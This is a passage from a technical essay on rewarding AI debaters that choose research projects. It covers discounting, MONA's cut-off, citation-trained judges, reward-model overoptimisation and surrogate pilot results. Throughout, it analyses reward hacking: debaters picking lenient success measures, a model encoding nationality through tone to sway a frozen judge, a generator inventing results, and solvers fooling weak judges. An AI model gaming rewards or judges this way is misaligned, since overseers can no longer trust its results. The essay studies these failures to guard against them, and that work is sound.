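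The bound is too loose for choosing a discount factor. With $\gamma_e=0.99$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the left-hand term alone allows a loss of 90% of the largest possible return. In experiments on 1,000 randomly generated problems with an evaluation factor of 0.99, the best planning factor averaged less than 0.7, even with the largest datasets. The best planning factor rose with the amount of data in almost every problem.

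Similar benefits can appear when an agent learns a value function. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) showed that for several temporal difference methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty that discourages the value function from fitting noise. The size of the benefit depended strongly on the data.

A laboratory could face this problem if it used a learned model of how a field develops to plan a programme of projects. The model's errors would build up from one project to the next, so a shorter planning horizon might give better plans.

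### One decision and one late reward

A funding debate usually leads to one decision and, much later, one result. Discounting then does nothing to reduce noise. If the result arrives after $D$ months, the discount multiplies both the difference $d$ between good and weak proposals and the standard deviation $\sigma$ by $\gamma^D$. The ratio that determines how many examples the laboratory needs stays the same:

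$$\frac{\gamma^{2D}\sigma^2}{\gamma^{2D}d^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

In the running example, a monthly discount factor of 0.97 over 18 months reduces the difference from 0.10 to 0.058 and the variance from 0.125 to 0.042. The variance divided by the square of the difference is 12.5 before and after discounting, so the laboratory still needs 100 finished projects of each kind.

The smaller reward may not make the updates smaller. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026) point out in *To Critic Or Not To Critic* that popular optimisers such as AdamW and Muon largely ignore the gradient's size and follow its direction.

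When projects have different delays, the discount factor no longer cancels, and training favours the ones that finish sooner. For directions X and Y, a monthly factor of 0.97 reduces the average variance from 1.39 to 0.11, but it also reverses the difference in value, from 0.50 in favour of Y to 0.12 in favour of X. The debaters would need only about 30% more examples to learn this wrong preference than to learn the right one without discounting.

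Ayoub, Asadi and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning*, analysed this preference for speed in language models that get one reward for a correct final answer. If a policy succeeds with probability $p$ and its successful attempts take $L$ steps on average, its discounted value for $\gamma$ close to 1 is about

$$p\,\bigl[1-(1-\gamma)(L-1)\bigr]$$

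When $\gamma$ is close enough to 1, the policy with the highest chance of success ranks first, and speed matters only between policies that are equally likely to succeed. Below some threshold, a faster policy can rank first even though it succeeds less often. The ranking of X and Y flips at $\gamma = 0.982$ for the same reason, with expected payoff in place of the chance of success.

In mathematics, discounting often shortened answers without reducing accuracy, for example by 22% and 13% for two models on one set of school problems. Those models could solve the problems with less text, but a slow research direction can't always be shortened, because some questions, such as whether a treatment prevents a disease over five years, take a long time to answer.

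Agents that need many steps are a closer comparison. Ma, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ProCredit*, trained agents to carry out requests across several apps, such as moving one alarm and switching off the others. Removing a discount of 0.95 per turn raised the share of completed tasks in all three models:

| Model size | Completed with $\gamma=0.95$ | Completed with $\gamma=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 68.5% | 71.5% |
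| 9 billion | 68.2% | 78.2% |
| 35 billion | 65.1% | 78.7% |

The discounted agents learned to take fewer turns, and their performance fell most on medium and hard tasks, where the extra turns were necessary. Ma and colleagues call this a "length tax". These tasks involved dozens of operations at most, but a debater choosing between research directions would face the same incentive to avoid the slowest ones.

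Discounting works well when speed is part of the goal. In *GEM*, Liu, Sims and colleagues (2025) trained a model to guess a number between 1 and 50 after hearing whether each guess was too high or too low. With lower discount factors, it learned to halve the range each time, which is the fastest strategy. *GROW* (2026) similarly reports that a moderately lower factor encourages efficient behaviour in tasks that need few steps.

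The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that nearly all training frameworks for language models set $\gamma=1$, meaning they don't discount later rewards. That is a sensible default for research debates too, unless the laboratory has decided how much to penalize delay.

### A hard cut-off

MONA's developers considered a different way to shorten the horizon. Instead of letting rewards fade, Farquhar and colleagues propose counting them for $M$ more steps and then stopping:

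$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{j=i}^{i+M}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r^I(s_j,a_j)\Bigr]+r^A(s_{i+M+1},a_{i+M+1})$$

The overseer's approval $r^A$ replaces everything after the cut-off. Rewards shortly before it can count in full, while later ones don't count at all.

A hard cut-off suits a developer who worries about reward hacking, because a smooth discount only reduces the reward from distant hacks. Suppose the team working on direction Y could choose a lenient measure of success that raised its recorded success rate from 20% to 50%. Even at a monthly factor of 0.97, this would raise Y's value from 0.13 to 0.32, which is higher than X's. With a cut-off after 24 months, a success recorded in month 60 would add nothing to Y's value. The protection is incomplete. Farquhar and colleagues note that rewards after the cut-off still shape the agent's later actions, which can indirectly affect what it does now.

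The drawback is that Y's value now depends entirely on the overseer's judgment. If the overseer sees no promise in Y after 24 months, Y is worth 0, even less than under the discount.

A longer cut-off doesn't always help. In MONA's gridworld, longer horizons tended to improve performance but also made reward hacking more common. Farquhar and colleagues constructed a small problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the path with the better two-step return ends badly.

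Smooth discounts can go wrong in the same way. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a path with rewards of 0, then 50, then −50. Its value is $50\gamma-50\gamma^2$, which is zero when $\gamma$ is 0 or 1 but 12.5 when $\gamma$ is 0.5, so an agent takes this path only at intermediate discount factors. A research project whose exciting pilot result later fails to replicate has a similar pattern of rewards.

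### A value estimate in place of the missing rewards

A laboratory that wants less noise, but doesn't mind waiting for good research, can stop after $k$ steps and add an estimate of what is still to come:

$$r_t+r_{t+1}+\cdots+r_{t+k-1}+V(s_{t+k})$$

There is no discount here, so a slow direction keeps its full value if the estimate is right. Schulman and colleagues explain that an estimate biases training only when it is wrong, whereas a discount biases training relative to the undiscounted objective however good the estimate is.

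The estimate also removes the effect of later luck, as it did after the pilot in the running example. If, after 24 months, direction Y is equally likely to have a 35% or a 5% chance of success, its average value is still 0.80, but the variance falls from 2.56 to 0.36, and the debaters get their reward three years earlier.

The laboratory will still rank Y above X unless it underestimates Y's value by more than 62.5%. Discounting by a monthly factor of 0.97 has the same effect on the ranking as underestimating Y by 81% relative to X, which is enough to put X first.

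Wei and colleagues studied when value estimates are worth using, in more than 1,200 training runs on simulated control, mathematics and computer tasks. They approximate how closely an update points in the right direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where $B$ is the number of attempts per update, $\nu$ measures the noise and $c$ is the limit that bias imposes. More attempts reduce the effect of noise but can't raise the result above $c$. With invented values, a method using estimates might have $c=0.8$ and $\nu=100$, while one using only final results has $c=1$ and $\nu=1000$. The method using estimates is then better for batches of up to 1,500 projects. In the experiments, estimates generally helped with small batches, and methods without them needed larger batches to catch up on longer or more complex tasks. A laboratory that finishes 100 projects a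 year is in the small-batch situation.

A value estimate trained on recorded successes doesn't provide MONA's protection, however, because it will favour projects with lenient measures.

The right choice therefore depends on why the developer wanted to discount:

| Reason | Suitable choice |
|---|---|
| Early results are worth more | A smooth discount based on the real cost of delay |
| Many noisy rewards follow each decision, or the planning model is inaccurate | A lower planning factor, tested on data kept out of training |
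| One noisy reward arrives late | No discount, with a value estimate at the cut-off |
| Debaters may exploit later rewards | A hard cut-off with the overseer's approval |

A laboratory can discount a value estimate for the value that delay actually removes. If a result loses 5% of its value each year, the estimate made after 24 months should be discounted for the full 60 months until Y produces its result. Y is then worth 0.62 on average, which is still more than X.

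## Rewarding debaters through a judge trained on past outcomes

A laboratory could train a model on the results of old projects until it predicts which ones succeed, and then use that model to judge new debates. The laboratory would wait for outcomes only once, before training the debaters, and get every later verdict in seconds. Unlike a value estimate made after a pilot, the judge's prediction comes before the project starts.

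No published experiment appears to have rewarded debaters this way. The closest experiments trained models to propose research ideas or rate papers, without debate. Other evidence comes from studies of how models exploit learned rewards.

### Learning scientific taste from citations

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained two models in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*. Scientific Judge reads the titles and abstracts of two papers and predicts which has more citations. Scientific Thinker proposes research ideas and gets its reward from the judge's choices. The researchers call this *reinforcement learning from community feedback* because the original signal comes from how a research community treated past work.

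The judge's training data came from 2.1 million preprints published through 2024. Older papers and papers in busy fields collect more citations, so each pair matched two papers from the same narrow field and a similar date. Pairs were kept only if their citation counts differed by at least eight and by at least 30% of the larger count. This left 720,341 pairs, 83% of them in physics. During training, the judge reasoned about each pair and chose a paper. It received a reward of 1 for choosing the more-cited paper and 0 for choosing the other.

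The table shows accuracy for two sizes of judge, both built on Alibaba's Qwen3. As in Wen and colleagues' tests, a judge had to choose correctly with the two options shown in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

| Judge | Papers through 2024, before and after training | Papers from 2025, before and after training |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 58.1% → 77.3% | 64.7% → 80.9% |
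| 30 billion parameters | 69.7% → 82.7% | 71.7% → 83.1% |

The judges remained accurate on papers newer than their training pairs. But Tong and colleagues counted those papers' citations in July 2026, seven to nineteen months after publication, so the test measures early attention more than lasting influence. The test also used only pairs in which one paper had at least twice as many citations as the other, so a laboratory choosing between two similar proposals should expect lower accuracy.

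OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 81.6% on the older papers without special training. On 1,000 pairs, the difference between its score and the trained 30-billion-parameter judge's is within sampling error. GPT-5.4 may have memorized which papers became famous, but it is still unclear from this result how much citation training would improve a frontier model.

### A tournament of ideas

To train Scientific Thinker, Tong and colleagues gave it 4,000 highly cited papers from 2025 and had it write eight follow-up ideas for each. The judge compared every idea with every other, which takes 28 comparisons. The reward for idea $i$ was the share of its seven contests that it won:

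$$r_i=\frac{1}{7}\sum_{j\neq i}s(i,j)$$

Here $s(i,j)$ is 1 if the judge prefers idea $i$ to idea $j$ and 0 otherwise. An idea that beats five rivals gets 0.71. Every contest has exactly one winner, so the average reward is always 0.5, regardless of the ideas' quality. A developer therefore can't tell from the average whether the ideas are improving or the generator is exploiting the judge.

The tournament resembles debate, except that no one argues for the ideas. A laboratory could add debaters to defend each idea, but would then need 28 debates for every prompt. Tong and colleagues used the smaller, less accurate judge for the tournament rewards.

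Tong and colleagues evaluated the ideas with three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For each of 200 papers, these models compared the trained generator's idea with one from the same generator before training, and the majority vote decided the winner. The trained 30-billion-parameter generator won 81.5% of the time, and 83.0% on papers published after its training papers. Nobody carried out any of the ideas, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

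The panel was also not very independent of the judge, because both judged which idea would get more citations. *When AI Writes, Who Gets Cited?* (2026) found that eleven models from three organisations ranked papers in nearly the same order, even with false author names and hidden citation counts. A generator that learns to score well with one model may therefore score well with the others without producing better ideas.

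Much of the improvement didn't depend on citation data either. When Tong and colleagues used an untrained judge to provide the rewards, the resulting generator won 73.0% of its comparisons. Training the judge on citations raised this to 81.5%. Since 50% would mean no improvement, the untrained judge accounted for 23 points of the 31.5-point improvement.

An example from Tong and colleagues shows another problem. The generator proposed a new way to train reasoning models, and its abstract stated that the method recovered more correct answers in mathematics and programming, though nobody had run it. The prompt had asked for a typical academic abstract, and the generator also invented results before it was trained. The judge had learned from abstracts of finished papers, where such sentences normally report real findings, so inventing a better result could be an easy way to win. A laboratory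 would be safer training its judge on old proposals written before anyone knew the results.

### Rating papers by their later citations

Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to give papers a rating that predicts their citations. They first taught a seven-billion-parameter model to imitate human peer reviews. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on accepted papers whose citation counts they knew. For a paper with $c$ citations, they computed a target score

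$$\hat c=\min\left(10,\frac{c}{5}\right)$$

and rewarded a rating $r$ between 1 and 10 with

$$R=10-1.8\,|r-\hat c|+4\cdot\mathbb{I}(c>150\text{ and }r\geq7)$$

The last term is a bonus of 4 for a rating of at least 7 on a paper with more than 150 citations. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 4 earns 10 and a rating of 6 earns 6.4. For a paper with 200 citations, a rating of 6 earns 2.8, while a rating of 7 earns 8.6 because of the bonus.

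Rasool and colleagues tested ReviewGuard on papers that one conference had rejected and another venue later published. Among the 1,000 most cited of these, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.78 with citations, compared with 0.68 for the model trained only to imitate reviews and 0.49 for the original reviewers. Of the rejected papers that later had a high impact, ReviewGuard rated 10.2% at 7 or higher, while the reviewers rated 1.8% that high.

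These figures call for some caution. The same method's correlation was only 0.46 on the validation papers that Rasool and colleagues used to choose settings, and they don't explain the gap. The model may also have recognised some papers. One of its successes is MMBench, a test for models that process images. Reviewers for a 2024 conference gave it 5.25, ReviewGuard gave it 7.70, and it collected 1,618 citations. The underlying model also dates from 2024, so its training data could have mentioned MMBench.

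The formula can also lead the judge to underrate ambitious research. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a risky paper has an 80% chance of 5 citations and a 20% chance of 200, for an average of 44, while a safe paper is certain to get 20. Because the reward depends on the absolute error, the judge does best by predicting the likelier result. It should give the risky paper a 1 and the safe paper a 4, even though the risky paper averages more than twice as many citations.

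Tong and colleagues' reward has the same bias, because the safe paper wins the comparison 80% of the time. A debater trained by either judge would learn to recommend safe projects. Training the judge to minimize squared error on the uncapped citation count would correct this, since the best prediction would then be the average count. But a few papers with thousands of citations would dominate the training.

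### Merit, fashion and missing information

The judges' high accuracy raises the question of what they have learned. Suppose the laboratory in the running example collects random pairs of finished projects in which one succeeded and the other failed. About half of these pairs contain one good and one weak proposal, and the good one succeeded in 69% of those pairs. In the other half, both proposals are equally good, so the judge can only guess. A judge that recognised good proposals perfectly would predict the winner only 60% of the time.

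Citation judges exceed 80% accuracy partly because the papers in their test pairs have very different citation counts. Citations may also depend on things that are easy to see in an abstract, such as whether the topic is popular. Tong and colleagues' larger judge predicted online attention (mentions on social media, in the news and elsewhere) with 86.3% accuracy, although it was trained only on citations.

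Popularity can't explain all of the improvement, because training still raised accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points when Tong and colleagues tested pairs linked to the same computer scientist and pairs on closely related topics. But a good prediction of citations can rest on poor reasons to fund research. In the printed example, Gemini 3 Pro chose the trained generator's idea partly because it was "better-branded", and GLM-5 chose it on the grounds that researchers adopt and cite small changes to a reward function faster than changes to pretraining.

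Rasool and colleagues warn that their system could encourage authors to chase citations. They also did not adjust for differences between fields or for self-citation. A debater rewarded by such a judge would likewise have an incentive to choose a fashionable field.

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that a judge that sees only a finished text can't tell whether the author checked a claim of novelty against the literature. The judge can therefore reward hiding earlier work and penalise citing it. Giving the judge a search tool didn't remove the problem.

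Debate could help here, because a critic gains by pointing out the earlier work. But a judge trained on abstracts has had no critics' arguments in its training data. The laboratory could have debaters argue about old proposals, then train the judge on the transcripts and the known results. The transcripts would soon become outdated, because the debaters will learn new arguments once they start training against the judge. The judge's training data won't include the outcomes of proposals debated with those arguments.

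### Optimising too hard against a learned judge

Researchers call this problem *reward model overoptimisation*. Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured it in 2023 by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human raters and training other reward models on its choices. As they optimised outputs for the trained models, the gold model's scores for those outputs rose at first and later fell.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, studied how much more training data helps. Let $M$ be the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, and let $K$ measure how far optimisation moves the outputs away from the original model's. In a simplified setting where the quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, they proved that the true improvement is at most

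$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, optimising harder doesn't raise the limit and may make the outputs worse.

Because the logarithm grows slowly, ten times as many pairs as Tong and colleagues used would raise the limit on improvement by only about 8% if $p$ were 1. In experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, Aouad and colleagues found that the best achievable improvement closely followed $\sqrt{\log M}$. They selected the best of up to 8,192 answers, or reweighted those answers, rather than training a model on the rewards.

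For a judge trained on citations, the "true" reward in this formula would be citations. Collecting more pairs makes the judge better at predicting citations, but doesn't make citations a better measure of merit.

Larger reward models seem to help. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) summarises earlier results in which they led to better final outputs, while the size of the model being optimised made little difference. But the original research compared only two sizes of that model.

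Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, shows that training against a fixed judge can fail even to produce the initial improvement. Wang trained small models to solve school mathematics problems, with judges that couldn't see the correct answers. These are the results for the smallest solver, with 0.5 billion parameters, after 150 training steps:

| Size of the judge | Solutions the judge accepted | Solutions that were correct |
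|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

None of Wang's 12 combinations of solver and judge improved accuracy by more than four percentage points at any stage. Training on correct answers improved the larger solver by 5.4 points but did not clearly improve the small one. The small solver may therefore have failed to improve for reasons other than the judges, though training against the two weaker judges in the table clearly made it worse.

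Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training generally ended up accepting fewer wrong answers, but judges of similar size from different model families differed widely. A laboratory should therefore compare several judges on old projects before choosing one, though trained debaters could still fool a judge that was accurate on those projects. Wang's judges had no training on outcomes and no critic to help them, so the size of the effect may differ in a research debate.

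### When approval depends on results

Training a judge on outcomes may also bring back the multi-step reward hacking that MONA removes, because MONA prevents it only when approval doesn't depend on later results.

Farquhar and colleagues tested this condition in their loan environment by passing each summary of an application to a separate, frozen model, which made the decision. The score of that decision was used as the approval for the summary. Training still covered only one step at a time.

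The hacking returned. The model again conveyed nationality through tone, and the frozen model responded to the tone without being trained to. Changing only the applicant's nationality changed the loan decisions, but not when the approval came from a model that rated the summaries without seeing the result of any decision.

A research proposer could do something similar if its reward came from a trial run of the project. It could word the plan so that the people or agents running the trial choose a lenient measure of success, which would let it hack the reward without controlling the later steps itself.

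### Six ways to produce approval

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to produce approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety. The right-hand column applies each to a funding debate.

| Source of approval | In a funding debate |
|---|---|
| 1. The overseer predicts whether the action would help the overseer finish the task | The judge asks whether its own team could make the project work |
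| 2. The overseer predicts the action's value if the AI continues the task | The judge estimates what the project would achieve with AI researchers |
| 3. A more powerful predictor makes the estimate | A prediction market or a team of specialists advises the judge |
| 4. The overseer finishes the task, in a simulator or in reality, and uses the result | A human team tries the project first |
| 5. The AI finishes the task in a simulator | AI researchers carry out a simulated project |
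| 6. The AI finishes the task in reality, and the overseer adds up the later rewards | The laboratory waits for the real outcome |

The first method is very restrictive, because the overseer can approve only plans that it could complete itself. Farquhar and colleagues expect the second to be the right choice in many cases and used it in their main experiments. The fifth gives up most of MONA's benefits, but the AI still can't learn to exploit features of the world that the simulator leaves out. The sixth is ordinary reinforcement learning. Farquhar and colleagues left testing how safety changes across this range to others.

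An outcome-trained judge fits best under method 3, as a predictor whose predictions may reflect more knowledge than the laboratory's staff have. It gives its verdict before the project starts, so the project's result can't affect the verdict, and the judge satisfies MONA's condition for each individual decision. This is an important difference from the loan experiment, where the frozen model reacted to every new summary and a new trick could earn a reward immediately. A fixed judge rewards a new trick only if it resembles something that predicted success in the training data, or if the judge happens to misjudge it.

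Method 3 has an especially serious weakness here. A predictor may approve a hack because it predicts that the hack will score highly, as in Farquhar and colleagues' example of a prediction market. Suppose the judge perfectly predicts how often each of the three versions of a good proposal records a success, and the laboratory uses these predictions as rewards. The multipliers are then the same as for the outcome reward: −0.10 for the plain and overstated versions and +0.20 for the version with a lenient measure.

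A judge that predicted recorded success perfectly would remove delay and luck from the debaters' rewards and stop rewarding overstated evidence, but debaters would still have an incentive to choose lenient measures of success. Making the judge more accurate therefore makes this problem worse.

The laboratory can reduce the problem by training the judge on independently tested outcomes. If another team had tested every old project, the judge would learn that lenient measures don't improve the results. It would predict a 20% success rate for all three versions, so none would have an advantage. Independent tests are expensive, but the laboratory could reuse each test's result in training the judge.

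### A small test of learned approval

To replace the perfect approval in MONA's camera gridworld, Heath trained two simple classifiers on moves from past attempts. One estimated the probability that a move came from an attempt that ended as intended, and the other estimated the probability that it came from a hack. The approval was the first probability minus the second.

The agent trained with this approval never hacked, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for perfect approval. The classifiers for that run learned from 512 examples. None of Heath's agents trained for more than 3,072 steps, and most settings had only one run.

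The short training may explain the result, but Heath also suggests that the classifiers' signal may have been too weak for the agent to learn any strategy from it. Longer training could therefore produce either a competent agent or one that hacks.

Even a successful version would be hard to apply to research. Heath could label the hacks because anyone can see when the agent blocks the camera. But a laboratory often can't tell which of its past successes came from a lenient measure, so it couldn't train the classifier needed to subtract them.

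### Whether to retrain the judge

A fixed judge becomes less reliable as the field changes and the debaters discover its mistakes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows overoptimisation, though each round helps less. A laboratory could similarly retrain its judge whenever projects finish.

But retraining the judge on projects that the debaters recommended moves the scheme towards method 6. Suppose some proposers started using lenient measures of success by chance. Eighteen months later, the laboratory would have recorded an unusually high success rate for their projects. The retrained judge would learn to favour such proposals, and the next debaters would learn to write more of them. This hack would develop without anyone planning it, even though no single reward depended on the result of its own project.

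The laboratory could instead retrain the judge on projects that its debaters didn't help choose, such as those of other research groups. This would keep the judge up to date with the field without rewarding the debaters' tricks, but it wouldn't teach the judge to resist their latest arguments.

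## Correcting many verdicts with a few measured outcomes

A laboratory that finishes 100 projects a year has too few results to train debaters on directly, but it can use those results to correct the judge's verdicts. It can also reward debaters based on pilot results instead of waiting for final ones, or use outcomes only to check the judge. Nobody appears to have tried any of this on debates about research, so the evidence comes from statistics, experiments at technology companies, and training on mathematics, human preferences and short machine-learning experiments.

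### Measuring the judge's average error

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, showed how to combine many cheap predictions with a few real measurements. Suppose a laboratory has verdicts $V$ on $N$ proposals, and both verdicts and outcomes $Y$ for another $n$. Its estimate of the average outcome is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}V_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-V_i)$$

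The first term is the average verdict, and the second is the average of outcome minus verdict over the projects where the laboratory knows both. In the running example, the judge endorses half of 2,000 proposals. It also endorsed 50 of 100 finished projects, and 15 of those 100 succeeded. The second term is therefore $0.15-0.50=-0.35$, and the estimated success rate is $0.50-0.35=0.15$, or 15%. The estimate is right on average no matter how inaccurate the judge is.

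Adding the same gap to every verdict wouldn't change the debaters' training, because the policy gradient subtracts the average reward anyway. The laboratory has to measure the gap separately for different kinds of proposal. These are the corrected rewards for the three versions of a good proposal from the earlier comparison:

| Version | Average verdict | Gap | Corrected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
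| Plain | 0.70 | −0.50 | 0.20 |
| Lenient measure | 0.70 | −0.20 | 0.50 |
| Overstated evidence | 0.85 | −0.65 | 0.20 |

A corrected verdict equals the outcome on average, so it gives debaters all the incentives of an outcome reward, including the ones MONA was designed to remove. Debaters no longer increase their reward by overstating the evidence, but they do increase it by choosing a lenient measure.

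The finished projects also have to be a random sample of the proposals. If the laboratory carried out only the projects the judge endorsed, 17% would succeed, and the average gap between outcome and verdict would be −0.83. Adding that to the average verdict of 0.50 gives an impossible success rate of −33%. A funding lottery would fix this if each finished project were weighted by the inverse of its chance of being funded, but the simplest methods don't include such a lottery. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most uses of the technique in AI evaluation assume that the choice of which cases to measure didn't depend on earlier results.

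The judge also must not have learned from the outcomes used to correct it. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data for training and correction makes the prediction errors look too small. A judge that had memorised the results of 100 projects would show no gap between its verdicts and those results, however badly it judged new proposals.

### How few outcomes the correction saves

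The laboratory wants the correction to reduce the number of finished projects it needs, as well as remove bias. In its original form, the correction increases that number in the running example. The variance of $Y-V$ is 0.36, compared with 0.13 for outcomes alone, so the laboratory would need 2.8 times as many outcomes as it would if it ignored the verdicts.

*PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving the verdicts a weight that depends on how informative they are. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that with the best weight and many more verdicts than outcomes, the variance is about

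$$\frac{\sigma_Y^2}{n}\,(1-\rho^2)$$

where $\sigma_Y^2$ is the variance of the outcome and $\rho$ is the correlation between verdict and outcome. The number of outcomes needed therefore falls by a fraction $\rho^2$. When verdict and outcome are both yes or no, as here, no unbiased method using the same verdicts can do better in large samples.

The laboratory also has to estimate the weight from its few outcomes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, proved that for normally distributed data the verdicts help only if the correlation exceeds $1/\sqrt{n-2}$. Below that, errors in the weight do more harm than the verdicts do good. Their rule is only a rough guide for yes-or-no outcomes, but it gives the last column here:

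| Judge | $\rho^2$ | Outcomes needed instead of 1,000 | Outcomes needed before verdicts help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right about quality 70% of the time | 0.3% | 997 | About 320 |
| Always right about quality | 2% | 980 | About 53 |
| Right 70% of the time, if quality explained half the variance in results | 8% | 920 | About 15 |

At 100 projects a year, the laboratory would wait more than three years for the 70% judge's verdicts to become useful, and the verdicts would then save it three projects in a thousand. The best weight on the verdicts is 0.04, so the laboratory would rely almost entirely on outcomes. Even a perfect judge would hardly help, because it still couldn't predict which good projects will be lucky.

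The correction saves more runs when results are easier to predict. In the tests of small machine-learning changes, Claude Opus 5.5's forecasts shared 49% of their variation with the results, which would nearly halve the number of runs needed to estimate an average effect. The saving is largest for these runs, but they are cheap, so the laboratory has the least need to reduce their number.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting the judge's errors can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half. The savings in their experiments were even smaller.

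### Correcting the training updates

In training, a developer can apply the correction to the gradient, which avoids having to sort proposals into kinds. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, describe an existing method called PP-SSL, which uses

$$g=g_n^{Y}+\lambda\,\bigl(g_N^{V}-g_n^{V}\bigr)$$

Here $g_n^Y$ is the average update from outcomes on the $n$ finished projects, $g_n^V$ is the average update from verdicts on the same projects, $g_N^V$ is the average update from verdicts on all the other debates, and $\lambda$ is the weight on verdicts. With $\lambda=1$, a proposer whose project has finished gets credit equal to the outcome minus the verdict, which is −1 if the judge ruled for the proposer and the project then failed.

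Frankel and colleagues proved that the variance of this update can't fall below a floor proportional to $1/n$, however many verdicts the developer adds, except in the special case where the two kinds of update vary together perfectly. They therefore accept some bias in return for less noise. With plenty of verdicts, the best share of the judge's bias to correct is

$$a=\frac{B^2}{B^2+S/n}$$

where $B$ is the size of the bias and $S/n$ is the noise left after the best unbiased correction.

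Suppose a judge that predicts success rates overrates one style of proposal by 5 percentage points relative to another, and the laboratory has finished 50 projects in each style. An estimate of the difference between the styles based only on those outcomes would typically be off by about 7 points. The best mixture of that estimate and the judge's corrects a third of the judge's bias and is typically off by about 4 points, slightly better than the judge's 5.

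In one experiment, Frankel and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on school mathematics. An answer checker scored some of the problems and a less reliable reward model scored the rest. The model reached 72.1% accuracy with 5% of the problems checked and 75.2% with 30%. PP-SSL scored 1.5 to 2 points lower, and training on the checked problems alone scored lower still.

The method also did well when its cheap labels came from weak reward models with real biases. It gained 5 points over using only human labels even when the cheap labels agreed with people 50% of the time, which is no better than chance. Some of its advantage may therefore come from something other than the labels' information, such as steadier training.

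In these experiments, the answer checker scored the model's latest answers, so the correction reflected what the model had just learned. A research laboratory that waits 18 months for outcomes measures the judge's error on old debates, so its correction misses any new way the debaters have since found to mislead the judge. Accepting some bias in the correction then leaves them more of the judge's error to exploit.

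### Pilot results in place of final ones

The laboratory could reward an early measurement instead of correcting the judge's predictions. Economists face the same delay when they study job training, which can affect earnings for decades. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019) combine several short-term results into a "surrogate index" that predicts the long-term one. In a Californian job-training experiment, they found that employment in the first six quarters could substitute for employment over nine years. The standard errors were 35% lower because the index leaves out much of the chance variation in later outcomes.

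*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out the assumptions. Applied to research, the first is that no outside factor influences both which proposal the laboratory carries out and the final result. Random assignment ensures this. The second is that the proposal affects the final result only through what the pilot measures. The third is that the relation between pilot results and final results is the same for new projects as for old ones.

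The pilot in the running example met these conditions. The chance of success was 30% after a good pilot and 5% after a bad one, whatever the quality of the proposal, so the laboratory could use those percentages as rewards.

Training against the pilot can break the second condition. Suppose a proposer learns to suggest pilots that test only the easiest case. Weak proposals now produce a good pilot 80% of the time instead of 20%, but still succeed only 10% of the time. Their average reward becomes

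$$0.8\times0.30+0.2\times0.05=0.25$$

which is higher than the 0.20 that good proposals earn with an honest pilot. The index was accurate for every old project, and it now trains the proposer to write weak proposals with easy pilots.

Technology companies also face this problem. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms. These platforms usually test changes for days or weeks but care about results months later. One participant described how a company might notice that users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, and then send everyone a notification every seven days. Activity on day 7 would rise but would no longer predict activity on day 60.

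Short-term results are often reliable when nobody is trying to exploit them. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) compared 14-day and 63-day results in 200 Netflix tests and found that the conclusions agreed about 95% of the time. But the 14-day index identified only 65–79% of the changes that the 63-day results would have justified launching. Participants in the workshop thought complete reversals were rare, except in a few areas such as content quality. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for some users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. Similarly, an exciting pilot could win a judge's immediate approval but lead to poor research outcomes.

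An index can also mislead without any manipulation. A strong team tends to produce both good pilots and good final results, which makes pilots look more important than they are. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that hidden common causes like this lead to overestimates, and that a change can even improve the short-term measure while making the long-term result worse. The records also lack final results for projects that laboratories cancelled after bad pilots, so laboratories rarely learn which of those projects would have recovered.

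Kallus and Mao (2020), in *On the role of surrogates in the efficient estimation of treatment effects*, write that the usual conditions for surrogates "almost always fail in practice". They use short-term results only to make estimates from a few real outcomes more precise. This is much safer than trusting the short-term results completely, but it reduces the number of final outcomes needed by far less. By the same calculation as for verdicts, the reduction from using pilots this way in the running example would be 12%, compared with about 90% from trusting them completely. Most of the benefit of a pilot therefore depends on assuming that it can stand in for the final outcome, which training tends to make less true.

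### Rewarding ideas by running them

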